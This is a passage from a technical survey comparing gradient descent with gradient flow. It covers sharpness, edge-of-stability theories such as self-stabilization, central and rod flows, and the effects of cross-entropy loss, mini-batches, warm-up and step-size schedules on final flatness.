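In *Can Stability be Detrimental?*, Wang and Roberts (2024) trained fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and switched from a larger step size to a small one during training. The larger the first step size and the longer they kept it, the lower the sharpness peaked after the switch. A falling φ would produce this result, but the evidence is indirect because the peak sharpness under a small step size can differ from the sharpness at the GF end point.

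Wang and Roberts attribute the flattening to a rotation of the steepest directions of the loss, which gradually turn away from their earlier orientation when training becomes unstable. When they cut the step size to a fifth of its value before the instability had ended, the directions turned back. They conjecture that GD finds flatter regions through this rotation, but they prove the rotation only for simplified models.

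GD does not flatten a network if its step size shrinks whenever the sharpness grows. *Flatland* compares several rules for choosing the step size on 5,000 images, again with squared loss. With a rule that accepts only steps that lower the loss sufficiently, the step size kept decreasing while the sharpness kept increasing, as it does along GF. Cohen and colleagues had tested a similar rule, η = 1/λ at every step, on one network. The network trained more slowly than with a fixed step size of 1/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial sharpness, because the steps became too small.

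The rules that often led GD to the lowest possible sharpness allow the loss to rise temporarily. For a network with K output classes, the lowest possible sharpness is 2/K. Changing the bias of one output unit shifts that output equally for every image, so the curvature in that direction is 2/K whatever the other weights are, and the sharpness cannot be lower. Among the networks tested, the lowest possible sharpness is 0.077 for a convolutional network with 26 classes, 0.2 for a ResNet-34 with 10 and 0.02 for a VGG11 with 100.

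Some of these very flat runs failed to fit the data. They stalled at points where the gradient was almost zero but the loss was high, and the eigenvalues suggest that at least some of these points were saddles. When η exceeds K, the threshold 2/η is below 2/K, so no point is flat enough to be stable. Keeping η below K let GD move through slightly sharper valleys, and runs that had stalled then trained successfully. Very low sharpness during training can therefore mean that GD has not found a solution in these networks, so before comparing GD with GF, one has to check that both have fitted the data.

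Apart from the slight early rises in φ, none of these experiments recorded a network in which GF ended flatter than full-batch GD. Most could not have, because they did not run GF to convergence. The two-weight network suggests looking for such cases at initializations with a large residual and at step sizes near the largest at which GD converges. Liang and Montúfar trained a ReLU network at such step sizes but did not compare its final sharpness with that of the GF end point.

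## Explanations that do not depend on the architecture

In image networks of quite different designs, GFS sharpness φ fell to about 2/η, which suggests that gradient descent itself is the cause. Several analyses try to explain this by expanding the loss around the current weights, and they do not assume that the loss comes from a neural network. Below the stability threshold, a small correction to GF describes the effect of a finite step. At the threshold this correction fails, and GD's oscillation causes most of the flattening.

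### A modified loss for small steps

Over a time η, GF moves the weights from w to approximately

w − η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L,

where H is the Hessian. A GD step stops after the first two terms, so it misses the bend in the path that the third term describes. If we add a velocity of −(η/2)H∇L to GF, it lands almost exactly where GD does. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so this corrected flow is ordinary GF on the modified loss

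L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

Barrett and Dherin (*Implicit Gradient Regularization*, 2020) derived this loss by backward error analysis, a method from numerical analysis that looks for the differential equation a step-by-step procedure follows most closely. They proved that, for any sufficiently smooth loss, one GD step differs from the modified flow by an error of order η³, compared with η² for ordinary GF.

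The two-weight network confirms the correction. There ‖∇L‖² is ε²(a² + b²), and differentiating the imbalance C = a² − b² along the modified flow gives

dC/dt = −ηε²C.

Over a time η, the modified flow removes a fraction η²ε² of C to leading order, as the exact GD step does. The two agree only partially at larger steps. From the start (2, −1) with η = 0.15, GF ends at sharpness 3.61 and GD at 3.03. Solving the modified flow numerically gives about 3.28, which accounts for a little over half of the reduction from GF to GD.

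The same kind of expansion shows what a small step does to φ for a general loss. Since φ is constant along GF, its gradient is perpendicular to ∇L, so the first-order change in φ vanishes. If φ is smooth enough, what remains after one GD step is

½η² ∇Lᵀ(∇²φ)∇L,

where ∇²φ is the matrix of second derivatives of φ. A small step therefore lowers φ exactly when φ curves downwards along the direction of the gradient. In the two-weight network the change is −η²ε²C²/φ, which is never positive. Nothing in the expansion forces this sign for other losses, and in the two-feature model of Liu and colleagues φ rises slightly during the quiet steps.

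The penalty ‖∇L‖² is zero at every minimum, so it doesn't make one minimum better than another. It only changes the path, and in overparameterised models a different path can end at a different minimum. Barrett and Dherin point out that, where their approximation holds, GD cannot escape a local minimum. They don't calculate the largest step size for which the approximation is valid, but argue from experiments that it is valid for much of the range used in practice.

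The modified flow cannot approximate GD at the stability threshold. On a quadratic with curvature λ, it multiplies the error by e^(−ηλ(1 + ηλ/2)) over the time of one GD step. At ηλ = 0.1 this factor is 0.9003, close to GD's 0.9. At ηλ = 1.9 it is 0.025, while GD's factor is −0.9. The modified flow never overshoots, so it converges to minima that are unstable for GD. From the start (3, 0.3) with η = 0.25, it ends at a sharpness of about 9.13, as GF does, whereas GD ends at 6.66.

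Experiments in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* show the same limits in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01. Before the sharpness reached 2/η, GF was close to GD, and the modified flow was closer still. After that, both flows drifted away from GD. Most of the difference between GF and GD in this network arose at the edge of stability.

Barrett and Dherin also added the gradient penalty to the loss explicitly and found that it improved the test accuracy of a ResNet, which they took as support for their account of GD. But the extra term makes GD unstable at a lower curvature, which confounds the experiment. With η = 0.01 and the penalty that the theory assigns to a step size of 0.04, the sharpness of a convolutional network levelled off at about 78 instead of 200. The better accuracy could therefore come from stronger flattening at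 the edge of stability, which the modified loss doesn't describe.

### Why oscillation lowers the sharpness

In a valley with the loss L = ½λ(z)x², where z is the position along the valley floor and x the distance from it, the derivative with respect to z is ½λ′(z)x². This is zero on the floor, but elsewhere the downhill direction has a component towards the wider part of the valley, where λ is smaller. GD that bounces between the walls therefore also drifts towards flatter regions.

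Damian and colleagues call this effect self-stabilization and derive it for a general loss. Suppose that GD oscillates around a point w̄ along the sharpest direction u with amplitude x. Expanding the gradient gives

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xλu + ½x²∇λ.

The middle term changes sign with x, so it cancels over two steps, but the last term accumulates because x² is always positive. Each step therefore adds a displacement of about −(ηx²/2)∇λ, which is a small gradient descent step on the sharpness. The derivation uses third derivatives of the loss, which a quadratic approximation omits, and assumes that the largest eigenvalue is unique.

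We can check the size of this push in the two-weight network. Near a minimum with sharpness S = a² + b², an oscillation of amplitude x produces a residual of size x√S. The exact GD step shrinks C by the fraction η²Sx², and the push along −∇λ shrinks it by the fraction 2ηx². These fractions are equal when S = 2/η. The modified flow contains the right rule for C but fails at the threshold because its residual decays, whereas under GD the residual would persist.

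The push creates a feedback loop. Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. With simplifying assumptions about the directions of the gradients, each GD step gives

x ← −(1 + ηy)x

y ← y + η(α − βx²/2),

where α = −∇L·∇λ measures progressive sharpening and β = ‖∇λ‖². While x is small, α drives the sharpness up. Once y is positive, the oscillation grows exponentially, until x² exceeds 2α/β and the sharpness starts to fall. The oscillation keeps growing until y drops below zero, then shrinks, and the cycle begins again.

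Damian and colleagues show that a continuous version of these equations is equivalent to the Lotka–Volterra predator–prey model, in which populations cycle forever. A smaller oscillation at the start of a cycle leads to a larger overshoot in sharpness. This agrees with Yoo and colleagues' finding that the sharpness climbed further at higher numerical precision.

### What the theorem proves

Averaged over a cycle, the push cancels exactly the part of the gradient step that would raise the sharpness. GD therefore behaves approximately as if it were minimizing the loss subject to λ ≤ 2/η, so it follows the constrained path through the stable set.

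Damian and colleagues prove that GD stays close to this constrained path, and that the two-variable equations, with coefficients that change over time, predict the difference. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Progressive sharpening continues along the constrained path.
- Only one eigenvalue is near 2/η, and the others stay clearly below it.
- The fourth derivatives of the loss are small enough, relative to the third, for the expansion to be accurate.
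- The oscillation never becomes much smaller than its equilibrium size √(2α/β).

The guarantee holds for on the order of 1/(η√α) steps. In the simplified equations, a small cycle takes about 4.4/(η√α) steps, so the theorem covers a period comparable to one cycle, not a whole training run. The theorem doesn't prove that GD converges to a minimum, and it assumes progressive sharpening instead of explaining it.

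The evidence for longer periods is experimental. GD stayed close to the constrained path throughout training, while its distance from GF grew steadily, in a fully connected network and a convolutional network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and in a small Transformer trained to classify sentence sentiment. The assumption about fourth derivatives failed in some experiments, especially with logistic loss. A generalized version of the equations worked better in those cases, but using it requires knowing the exact shape of the loss along the sharpest direction.

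### The central flow

The individual cycles become hard to follow once several eigenvalues reach 2/η, because the oscillations interact and often look chaotic. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* avoids this difficulty by modelling only the average path. With one eigenvalue at the threshold, the average path follows

dw/dt = −∇L − (σ²/2)∇λ,

where σ² is the average of x². The remaining step is to find σ². Experiments show that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, so the derivation requires dλ/dt = 0, which only one value satisfies:

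σ² = −2(∇λ·∇L)/‖∇λ‖².

This equals the equilibrium 2α/β of the feedback loop. Substituting it removes the gradient's component along ∇λ, so the flow moves along the boundary of the region λ ≤ 2/η.

When several eigenvalues are at the threshold 2/η, a matrix Σ replaces σ² and describes how strongly GD oscillates in each direction. No eigenvalue may rise above 2/η, the oscillation must lie in the directions whose curvature equals 2/η, and Σ must be a valid covariance matrix. These three conditions determine Σ and allow an eigenvalue to drop below the threshold if GF would lower it. If all eigenvalues are below 2/η, Σ is zero and the central flow is the same as GF.

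The step size therefore sets both the speed of travel and the boundary that the path cannot cross. The central flow also doesn't require the gradient along u to vanish, so it avoids the stable-set objection that Kreisler and colleagues raised for scalar networks.

Proofs show that the loss never rises along the central flow and falls no faster than it would under GF at the same point, where its rate of change is −‖∇L‖². The claim that GD follows the central flow is unproved and rests on an informal derivation and experiments. The experiments used a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, as well as three sequence models that learned to sort short lists of numbers. The central flow usually stayed close to GD and also predicted the size of the oscillations. No parameter was fitted to the individual runs, although the condition that λ stays at 2/η came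 from observation.

The central flow matches GD less closely as the step size η grows, and at very large step sizes GD sometimes diverges although the flow never does. Kinked components such as ReLU and very large spikes also make the flow less accurate. The approximation is often better with squared loss than with cross-entropy. All the tests used full batches and small networks because simulating the flow takes a lot of compute.

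For the comparison with GF, the important quantity is φ. The ∇L part of the central flow leaves φ unchanged, so at the edge of stability, with one eigenvalue there, φ changes at the rate

dφ/dt = −(σ²/2)∇φ·∇λ.

Below the threshold, σ² is zero and φ stays constant. This matches the run on a diagonal linear network, where φ was constant until the sharpness crossed 2/η, after which φ fell. At the threshold, φ falls whenever ∇φ and ∇λ point in broadly similar directions. None of these theories includes a proof that the two gradients do so for a general loss, so φ could rise for part of a run.

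The central flow leaves out the slight flattening that the modified loss describes below the threshold. It also cannot explain why the sharpness in some runs ends well below 2/η after one large oscillation, as it did in the two-weight run at η = 0.25. That run is outside the flow's scope because its sharpness exceeds 2/η from the start.

### Central flow and rod flow compared

Regis and Chewi compared the central flow with a model that keeps track of the oscillation. Their rod flow represents two consecutive GD iterates as the ends of a rod, with midpoint w̄ and half-length vector δ. The midpoint moves along the average of the gradients at the two ends. For small δ, the rod changes according to

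dδ/dt = (ηH − 2I)δ,

where t counts steps and I is the identity matrix. The rod shrinks in directions with curvature below 2/η and grows in directions with curvature above it, so the sharpness can overshoot the threshold and return.

Both flows follow from one function of two points, the edge coupling, which Litman introduced in 2026:

L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η).

The derivatives of the edge coupling vanish exactly when a GD step from w leads to w′ and a step from w′ leads back to w, which means that either w = w′ is a stationary point or GD alternates between the two points. The edge coupling is a tool for deriving the flows, not a third flow to compare with GD.

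The central flow averages over whole cycles of the feedback loop, while the rod flow averages only over the alternation from one step to the next. Regis and Chewi tested this relation in a fully connected network with two eigenvalues at the threshold. At any moment the rod points in one direction, but it turns back and forth between the sharp directions. Its average over 250 steps closely matched the central flow's matrix Σ.

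They then measured the distance between GD and five such models on the fully connected network, the convolutional network and the vision transformer whose GF runs are described above. Two of the five were equivalent versions of the rod flow and gave the same results.

| Network | Closest model | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | rod flow | three to four times closer than the next best |
| Convolutional | rod flow | three to four times closer than the next best |
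| Vision transformer | central flow, slightly | all five within a factor of two |

In a longer run of the fully connected network, the errors rose about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the threshold and about twofold when a third did. Both flows still stayed more than ten times closer to GD than GF did.

The rod flow needs one adjustment that does not come from the theory. In exact arithmetic, the rod would shrink to almost nothing before the sharpness reaches 2/η, and the oscillation would then take too long to grow back. In real GD, rounding errors of about 10⁻⁸ stop the oscillation from shrinking that far. Regis and Chewi therefore set a minimum size for δ to imitate rounding, so that the rod flow starts oscillating at the right time. They have no proof that either flow stays close to GD.

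The theories differ in what they cover and in what supports them:

| Theory | Below 2/η | At 2/η | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified loss | slightly more accurate than GF | fails | proof for a single small step |
| Constrained path | not covered | GD stays near it | proof for about one cycle, under assumptions, and experiments |
| Central flow | same as GF | sharpness stays at 2/η | informal derivation and experiments |
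| Rod flow | nearly the same as GF | sharpness varies around 2/η | informal derivation, a minimum rod size and experiments |

### Methods that keep oscillating

Plain GD stops flattening once it settles below 2/η. Some modified versions keep oscillating, so they continue to move towards flatter minima even when η is tiny. One is normalized GD, which divides the gradient by its length:

w ← w − η∇L/‖∇L‖.

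Arora, Li and Panigrahi analyzed this method in 2022 for training close to a surface of minima. The self-stabilization argument shows informally what to expect there. At a distance x from the surface along the sharpest direction, the gradient has length λ|x|, so the effective step size is η/(λ|x|). This equals the threshold 2/λ when |x| = η/2. A smaller oscillation grows and a larger one shrinks, so its size stays near η/2. Putting this amplitude and step size into the formula for the push gives a displacement along the surface of about

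−(η²/4)∇log λ

per step. The method therefore descends on the logarithm of the sharpness. GF from a point this close to the surface ends at a nearby minimum, so φ falls as well.

Lyu and colleagues (2022) studied networks whose normalization layers make the loss independent of the overall scale of the weights. According to Damian and colleagues, Lyu's group proved that GD with weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) and a small enough step size reduces the sharpness of such a loss at w/‖w‖, where the weights are rescaled to length 1. Doubling all the weights leaves this loss unchanged but divides its sharpness by four. Weight decay shrinks the weights, so it raises the sharpness until GD reaches the edge of stability. There the oscillation pushes the weights towards directions with lower sharpness at unit length. The sharpness at unit length is related to φ but differs from it because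 it removes the effect of the weights' size.

### Large steps near the flattest minima

MacDonald and Vidal prove a similar result for GD with a fixed, large step size and squared loss. Let z be the position along the surface of minima and y the displacement along the sharpest direction. Near the flattest minima, they find coordinates in which one GD step is approximately

z ← z − ζy²∇λ(z)

y ← (1 − ηλ(z))y + y³,

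where ζ is positive and the displacement in every other steep direction shrinks. The first line is the self-stabilization push, now with rigorous control of the errors. The cubic term in the second line stops the oscillation from growing without limit.

These equations explain the three regimes that MacDonald and colleagues found for overparameterized least squares. Let λ* be the sharpness of the flattest minima. If η < 2/λ*, the oscillation eventually decays exponentially and dies out before the flattening is complete. If η = 2/λ*, it decays only like t^(−1/2), which is slow enough for GD to reach a flattest minimum. If η is slightly above 2/λ*, the oscillation never dies out, and the alternating orbit has a size proportional to √(ηλ* − 2).

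For η < 2/λ*, the proof also bounds how much flatter GD can become after it crosses the threshold. The sharpness's remaining excess over λ* shrinks by at most a factor that depends on the squared size of the oscillation at the crossing. A run that crosses with a small oscillation therefore ends with sharpness close to 2/η, as in Kreisler and colleagues' theorem for scalar networks.

The theorems assume that the minima form a smooth surface, that the largest eigenvalue is unique near the flattest minima, and that the sharpness rises quadratically away from them. They also require a condition on the third and fourth derivatives that gives the cubic term the right sign. MacDonald and Vidal verify these conditions for deep matrix factorization when the target has full rank and a single largest singular value, and every layer is at least as wide as the output. MacDonald and Vidal also correct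 a flawed step in the proof of the earlier result for one output.

MacDonald and Vidal's theorems are local, in that they assume GD starts near the flattest minima and don't show how it gets there. MacDonald and Vidal state that the theory doesn't explain progressive sharpening or the edge of stability, except at the very end of training.

### How often large steps reach the lowest sharpness

In *Flatland*, the step-size rules that brought image networks to the lowest possible sharpness choose a new step at every iteration. The main rule doubles the step while the resulting loss stays below a reference value, which can exceed the current loss, and halves it if the loss is too high.

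The paper proves that, under certain smoothness conditions, the gradient goes to zero with one version of this rule, and it proves a lower bound on the step size. With the settings used in the main experiments, the bound guarantees only that the product of step size and sharpness is at least about 1 near the point where GD converges. The measured product was very often above 2, from the start of training, so the claim that the method works at the edge of stability is supported by experiments, not by the bound.

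The experiments covered six kinds of network and four sets of images. In most cases, two versions of the rule reduced the sharpness to its minimum of 2/K for K classes. The paper does not report how often this happened for GD with a fixed step size, the method the other theories describe.

The runs that stalled without fitting the data hit exactly 2/K, often within the first 100 steps. In these runs, more than 95% of the units in at least one layer had outputs close to zero. Runs that trained well came close to 2/K only later, for example after 1,200 steps, and stayed slightly above it.

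These points don't fit the data, unlike the flattest minima in MacDonald and Vidal's theory, so the experiments don't show that GD finds the flattest solution that fits the data.

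## Cross-entropy loss, mini-batches and step-size schedules

Most of the results so far concern squared loss, full batches and a constant step size. In practice, people usually train classifiers with cross-entropy loss on mini-batches and change the step size during the run. Cross-entropy complicates the comparison between GF and GD the most, because GF often has no end point under this loss.

### A loss with no minimum

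Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. If a linear model can classify every training example correctly (the data are then "separable"), scaling up its weights makes it ever more confident. The loss falls towards zero but never reaches it. Logistic regression, the two-class linear case, shows this with one weight w and one example:

L(w) = ln(1 + e^(−w)).

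The loss ln(1 + e^(−w)) has sharpness e^w/(1 + e^w)², which peaks at ¼ when w = 0 and approaches zero as w grows. Gradient flow follows dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w), so w + e^w increases at rate 1. After a long time t, w is close to ln t, and the loss and the sharpness are both close to 1/t.

With cross-entropy loss on separable data, the sharpness tends to zero along gradient flow from every initialization. The sharpness of the gradient flow solution, φ, is therefore zero everywhere, and GD cannot lower it. Kreisler and colleagues point out that φ vanishes on separable data for any loss with an exponential tail, and they leave open what should replace it.

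Logistic regression has a finite minimum if the data are not separable, or if the loss includes a penalty on large weights. The loss is then convex and normally has a unique minimum, so φ has the same value at every point. A large step cannot find a flatter minimum, though it can prevent convergence. Meng and colleagues constructed non-separable data on which large-step GD fails to converge from some starting points, even though the minimum is stable. For separable data with a penalty, *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that GD still converges with large steps.

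### Comparing runs that never end

One can still compare GF and GD at equal training time (step size times number of steps) or at equal loss. The two comparisons can give different answers, as the one-weight example shows when both procedures start at w = 0:

| | GD, one step with η = 8 | GF after the same training time | GF at the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 8 | 8 | 57.6 |
| Weight w | 4 | 1.95 | 4 |
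| Loss | 0.018 | 0.133 | 0.018 |
| Sharpness | 0.018 | 0.109 | 0.018 |

At equal training time, GD's sharpness is one-sixth of gradient flow's, but only because GD has reduced the loss further. At equal loss, their sharpness is the same, since with one weight the loss determines the curvature. Networks with many weights can have the same loss at very different sharpnesses, so comparing them at equal loss is informative.

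Comparing runs at equal training time is more useful for finding out when GD leaves the GF path. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained three small networks on CIFAR-10 with batches of 4,096 images, ten optimizers and step sizes from 10⁻⁷ up to about 1. For optimizers with momentum, they multiplied the step size by the factor by which momentum amplifies a steady gradient. Plotted against training time, the runs with small steps almost coincided, while those with large steps left the common curve at the edge of stability. Every run lasted 200,000 steps, so plain SGD covered a training time of only 0.02 at the smallest step size and 200 at η = 0.001. Differences in final sharpness among the small-step runs therefore mostly reflect how far along the curve each one got.

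The peak sharpness along the GF path is still useful for predicting whether GD will become unstable, but not for predicting which of the two will end at a flatter solution. Yoo and colleagues restricted their account of progressive sharpening to squared loss because the late fall in sharpness under cross-entropy complicates comparisons. A natural substitute for φ would be the sharpness that GF, started from the current weights, reaches at a fixed low loss. None of the studies discussed here measured it during a GD run.

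### Faster training with large steps

For logistic regression, theorists have mostly studied how fast large steps reduce the loss. Their results also bound the sharpness, because the sharpness never exceeds the loss if every input has length at most 1. Once the loss is below 1/η, the sharpness is therefore at most half the stability threshold of 2/η. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) proved in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* that from that point on the loss falls at every step.

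They proved that on separable data, GD with any step size η reaches this stable phase within a number of steps proportional to η. After t more steps, the loss is at most about 1/(ηt), ignoring logarithmic factors. Over T steps in total, a step size proportional to T gives a loss of about 1/T². They also constructed a dataset on which the loss after T steps is at least of order 1/T if it never rises during training. They call the oscillating phase the edge of stability, but the sharpness eventually falls below 2/η and tends to zero, whereas with squared loss it stays near 2/η.

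Later work lowered the bound on how long the oscillating phase lasts. In the table, n is the number of examples and γ is the margin, which measures how clearly the classes separate.

| | Bound on the oscillating phase | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | proportional to η, for large η | two classes |
| Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* | independent of η | two classes, two dimensions |
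| Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* | a power of ln η | two classes, large enough η |
| Musat and Boumal (2026), in *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* | at most 4n/γ² + 1 steps | any number of classes, η above a threshold that depends on the data |

The last two results are compatible. Musat and Boumal fix the data and then increase η, and they show that in three or more dimensions no threshold on η that depends only on n and γ is enough. Their proof divides the weights by η. For very large η, the rescaled GD behaves like the perceptron, a classic algorithm that corrects the weights using only misclassified examples and stops after finitely many corrections. When it stops, the loss is exponentially small in η. In the one-weight example, a single step takes the loss to about e^(−η/2),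 whereas GF at time η still has a loss of about 1/η.

### Self-stabilization without a minimum

These proofs bound the loss but do not explain how the oscillation ends. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) connects convergence rates to self-stabilization, in which oscillation pushes the iterates towards flatter regions. The paper introduces the idea with the loss e^(−x)y², a valley along the x-axis that gets flatter as x grows.

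This loss does have minima, at every point with y = 0, so φ is well defined. GF conserves x + y²/4, which gives φ = 2e^(−x − y²/4). A GD step increases x + y²/4 by exactly η²e^(−2x)y², so for any step size, φ falls at every step unless y is already zero. From x = 0 and y = 0.1, GF ends at a sharpness of 1.995. From the same point, GD with η = 1.2 has a stability threshold of 2/η ≈ 1.67 and ends at a sharpness of about 1.26.

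For classification, Tarmoun and colleagues replace the x-axis with the line along the max-margin direction, the direction that separates the classes most clearly. Let a be the position along this line, b the displacement from it, ℓ(a) the loss on the line and H(a) the curvature across it. GD then approximately follows

b ← (1 − ηH(a))b

a ← a − ηℓ′(a) − (η/2)H′(a)b².

If b has several components, H is a matrix. Since ℓ and H both decrease as a grows, the last two terms both increase a. The loss on the line makes a grow even without oscillation, and the oscillation makes it grow faster. Tarmoun and colleagues prove that a grows at least linearly during the unstable phase, while H falls at least exponentially fast until it drops below the threshold. Afterwards a grows at least logarithmically and H falls at least as fast as 1/t.

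Their theorem requires GD to start near the line, with a step size that makes it oscillate without moving it far from the line. They verified the other assumptions only for symmetric data, in which every example has a mirror image in the other class, and for a similar multiclass model.

The step size can still affect the direction of the weights. If the examples closest to the class boundary do not cover all the directions across the line, part of b may never decay to zero. In one experiment, Tarmoun and colleagues used step sizes from one to three times 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial sharpness. Larger steps left a larger remainder and a larger angle to the max-margin direction, but these differences were not visible in the loss. With other data or initial weights, the remainder can shrink as the step size grows.

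### Why mini-batches lower the sharpness

Under SGD, the sharpness usually settles below 2/η, and smaller batches lower it further. A linear model with squared loss shows why. Suppose the N training inputs are perpendicular and each has squared length s. The full-batch sharpness is s/N, but the loss on a batch of B examples has curvature s/B, and each step multiplies the residuals in that batch by 1 − ηs/B. SGD is stable only if s/B is below 2/η, so the full-batch sharpness s/N must be below B/N times 2/η. With 1,000 examples and batches of 100, this limit is a tenth of 2/η.

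Real examples are not perpendicular, so the reduction is usually smaller and harder to calculate. Lee and Jang (2023), in *A New Characterization of the Edge of Stability*, replaced sharpness with a measure that depends on how batch gradients are distributed relative to the curvature. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, used Batch Sharpness, the average curvature of each batch's loss along its own gradient, weighted by the squared length of that gradient. In the perpendicular example, Batch Sharpness equals s/B. In their networks, trained on image data with squared loss, it rose to 2/η and stayed there for every batch size, while the full-batch sharpness settled lower.

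Agarwala and Pennington (2024), in *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability*, derived a different criterion from the variance of the residuals. Near a perfect fit, if all the Hessian's eigenvalues are far below 2/η, noise makes SGD unstable when

η/(2B) × (sum of the eigenvalues)

exceeds about 1. Many moderate eigenvalues can therefore destabilize SGD although none is near the threshold. With 100 eigenvalues of 1, η = 0.1 and B = 5, the expression is exactly 1, while the sharpness is a twentieth of 2/η. In a small network trained on 2,500 handwritten digits, their more exact version of this quantity rose above 1 at intermediate step sizes and then settled somewhat below it. They also found in a simplified model that noise slows the growth of the largest eigenvalues most, so SGD may never bring the sharpness up to 2/η.

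Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, add noise to the feedback loop of Damian and colleagues, whose equilibrium has a mean squared oscillation of 2α/β. Noise of variance σ² along the sharpest direction adds η²σ² to the squared oscillation at every step, so the oscillation can stay constant only if the curvature shrinks it by the same amount. This puts the sharpness below 2/η by

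ηβσ²/(4α).

Their measurements on image networks agreed with this formula, but an experiment by Andreyev and Beneventano seems to conflict with it. In that experiment, adding artificial noise to full-batch gradients did not make the sharpness settle well below 2/η unless the noise preserved the structure of mini-batches. The formula accounts only for the variance of the gradient noise, so it should predict sharpness below 2/η for artificial noise too. The variation in curvature between batches, which the formula leaves out, probably matters as well.

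### GFS sharpness under SGD and Adam

Kreisler and colleagues asked in 2023 whether φ also falls under SGD and Adam (the optimizer from which AdamW derives). None of the later studies discussed here measured this. In general, φ is unlikely to fall at every step of SGD. The gradient of φ is perpendicular to the full-batch gradient but not necessarily to a mini-batch gradient, so a step can raise φ by an amount proportional to η. These first-order changes cancel on average, so it remains open whether φ falls over a run. The theorem of Yoo and colleagues on layer imbalance suggests that it does in their two-layer model, but the theorem covers only one step.

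When Andreyev and Beneventano reduced the step size during an SGD run, the full-batch sharpness rose, but it settled at a lower value than in a run that used the small step size throughout. In the full-batch experiment of Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, sharpness rose all the way to the new threshold after the step size was reduced. The early large steps therefore had a lasting effect under SGD, which is indirect evidence that φ had fallen.

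Adam's stability depends on a rescaled Hessian, so there is no particular reason to expect φ, as defined for GD, to approach 2/η. *A Simple and Efficient Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (Kim and Lee) measures curvature along the optimizer's update, for which the stability boundary remains 2/η even with momentum or adaptive steps. This measure can replace ordinary sharpness, but not φ.

### Decreasing the step size

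For scalar networks, Kreisler and colleagues proved that φ still never increases when the step size η only decreases, provided that training starts in the invariant set S for the first step size. This holds because S grows as η shrinks. A smaller step changes the product of the weights less, so it cannot overshoot where a larger step did not, and the upper limit on φ is higher.

A longer phase of large steps therefore leaves a scalar network at least as flat, provided that the later steps are small enough to follow GF. In the two-weight run from (3, 0.3) with η = 0.25, for example, switching to GF after 5 steps gives a final sharpness of 9.04, and switching after 20 steps gives 6.66. Switching even later barely reduces the sharpness, because the residual is already close to zero. For nonlinear networks the claim is a conjecture, supported by the measured decreases in φ and by the step-size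 cuts of Wang and Roberts. The argument fails for cross-entropy on separable data because φ is zero from the start.

Classification can even favor increasing the step size during training, which is safe because the curvature vanishes along with the loss. Gong and Li cite a proof by Zhang and colleagues that gradient descent with step sizes adapted to the current loss reaches any target loss after about 1/γ² steps, which is optimal for methods that use only full-batch gradients.

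### Warm-up

Warm-up means starting with a small step size and increasing it. Kreisler and colleagues suggest, without proof, that warm-up may extend their theorem to more starting points. A starting point with a large residual can lie outside S for the intended step size but inside S for a smaller one. Training with the smaller step size first brings the product close to its target, after which the larger step size may be safe.

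This works for the depth-four start with x² = 2.5 and y² = 2. From there, GF ends at a sharpness of 4.12 and GD with η = 0.2 ends at 4.51. If GD takes its first step with η = 0.02 instead, the product drops from 5 to 2.26, which puts the weights inside S for η = 0.2. GD then continues with η = 0.2 and ends at about 4.08, slightly flatter than GF.

Warm-up can also prevent flattening. From (2.572, 2.572, 0.656, 0.656), GD with η = 0.2 ends at a sharpness of about 4.8 because the initial residual is large. With a slow warm-up, GD would instead follow GF to a point near the minimum where φ is still close to 13. Once η reached 0.2, φ would probably stop just below the threshold of 10, about twice the sharpness reached without warm-up.
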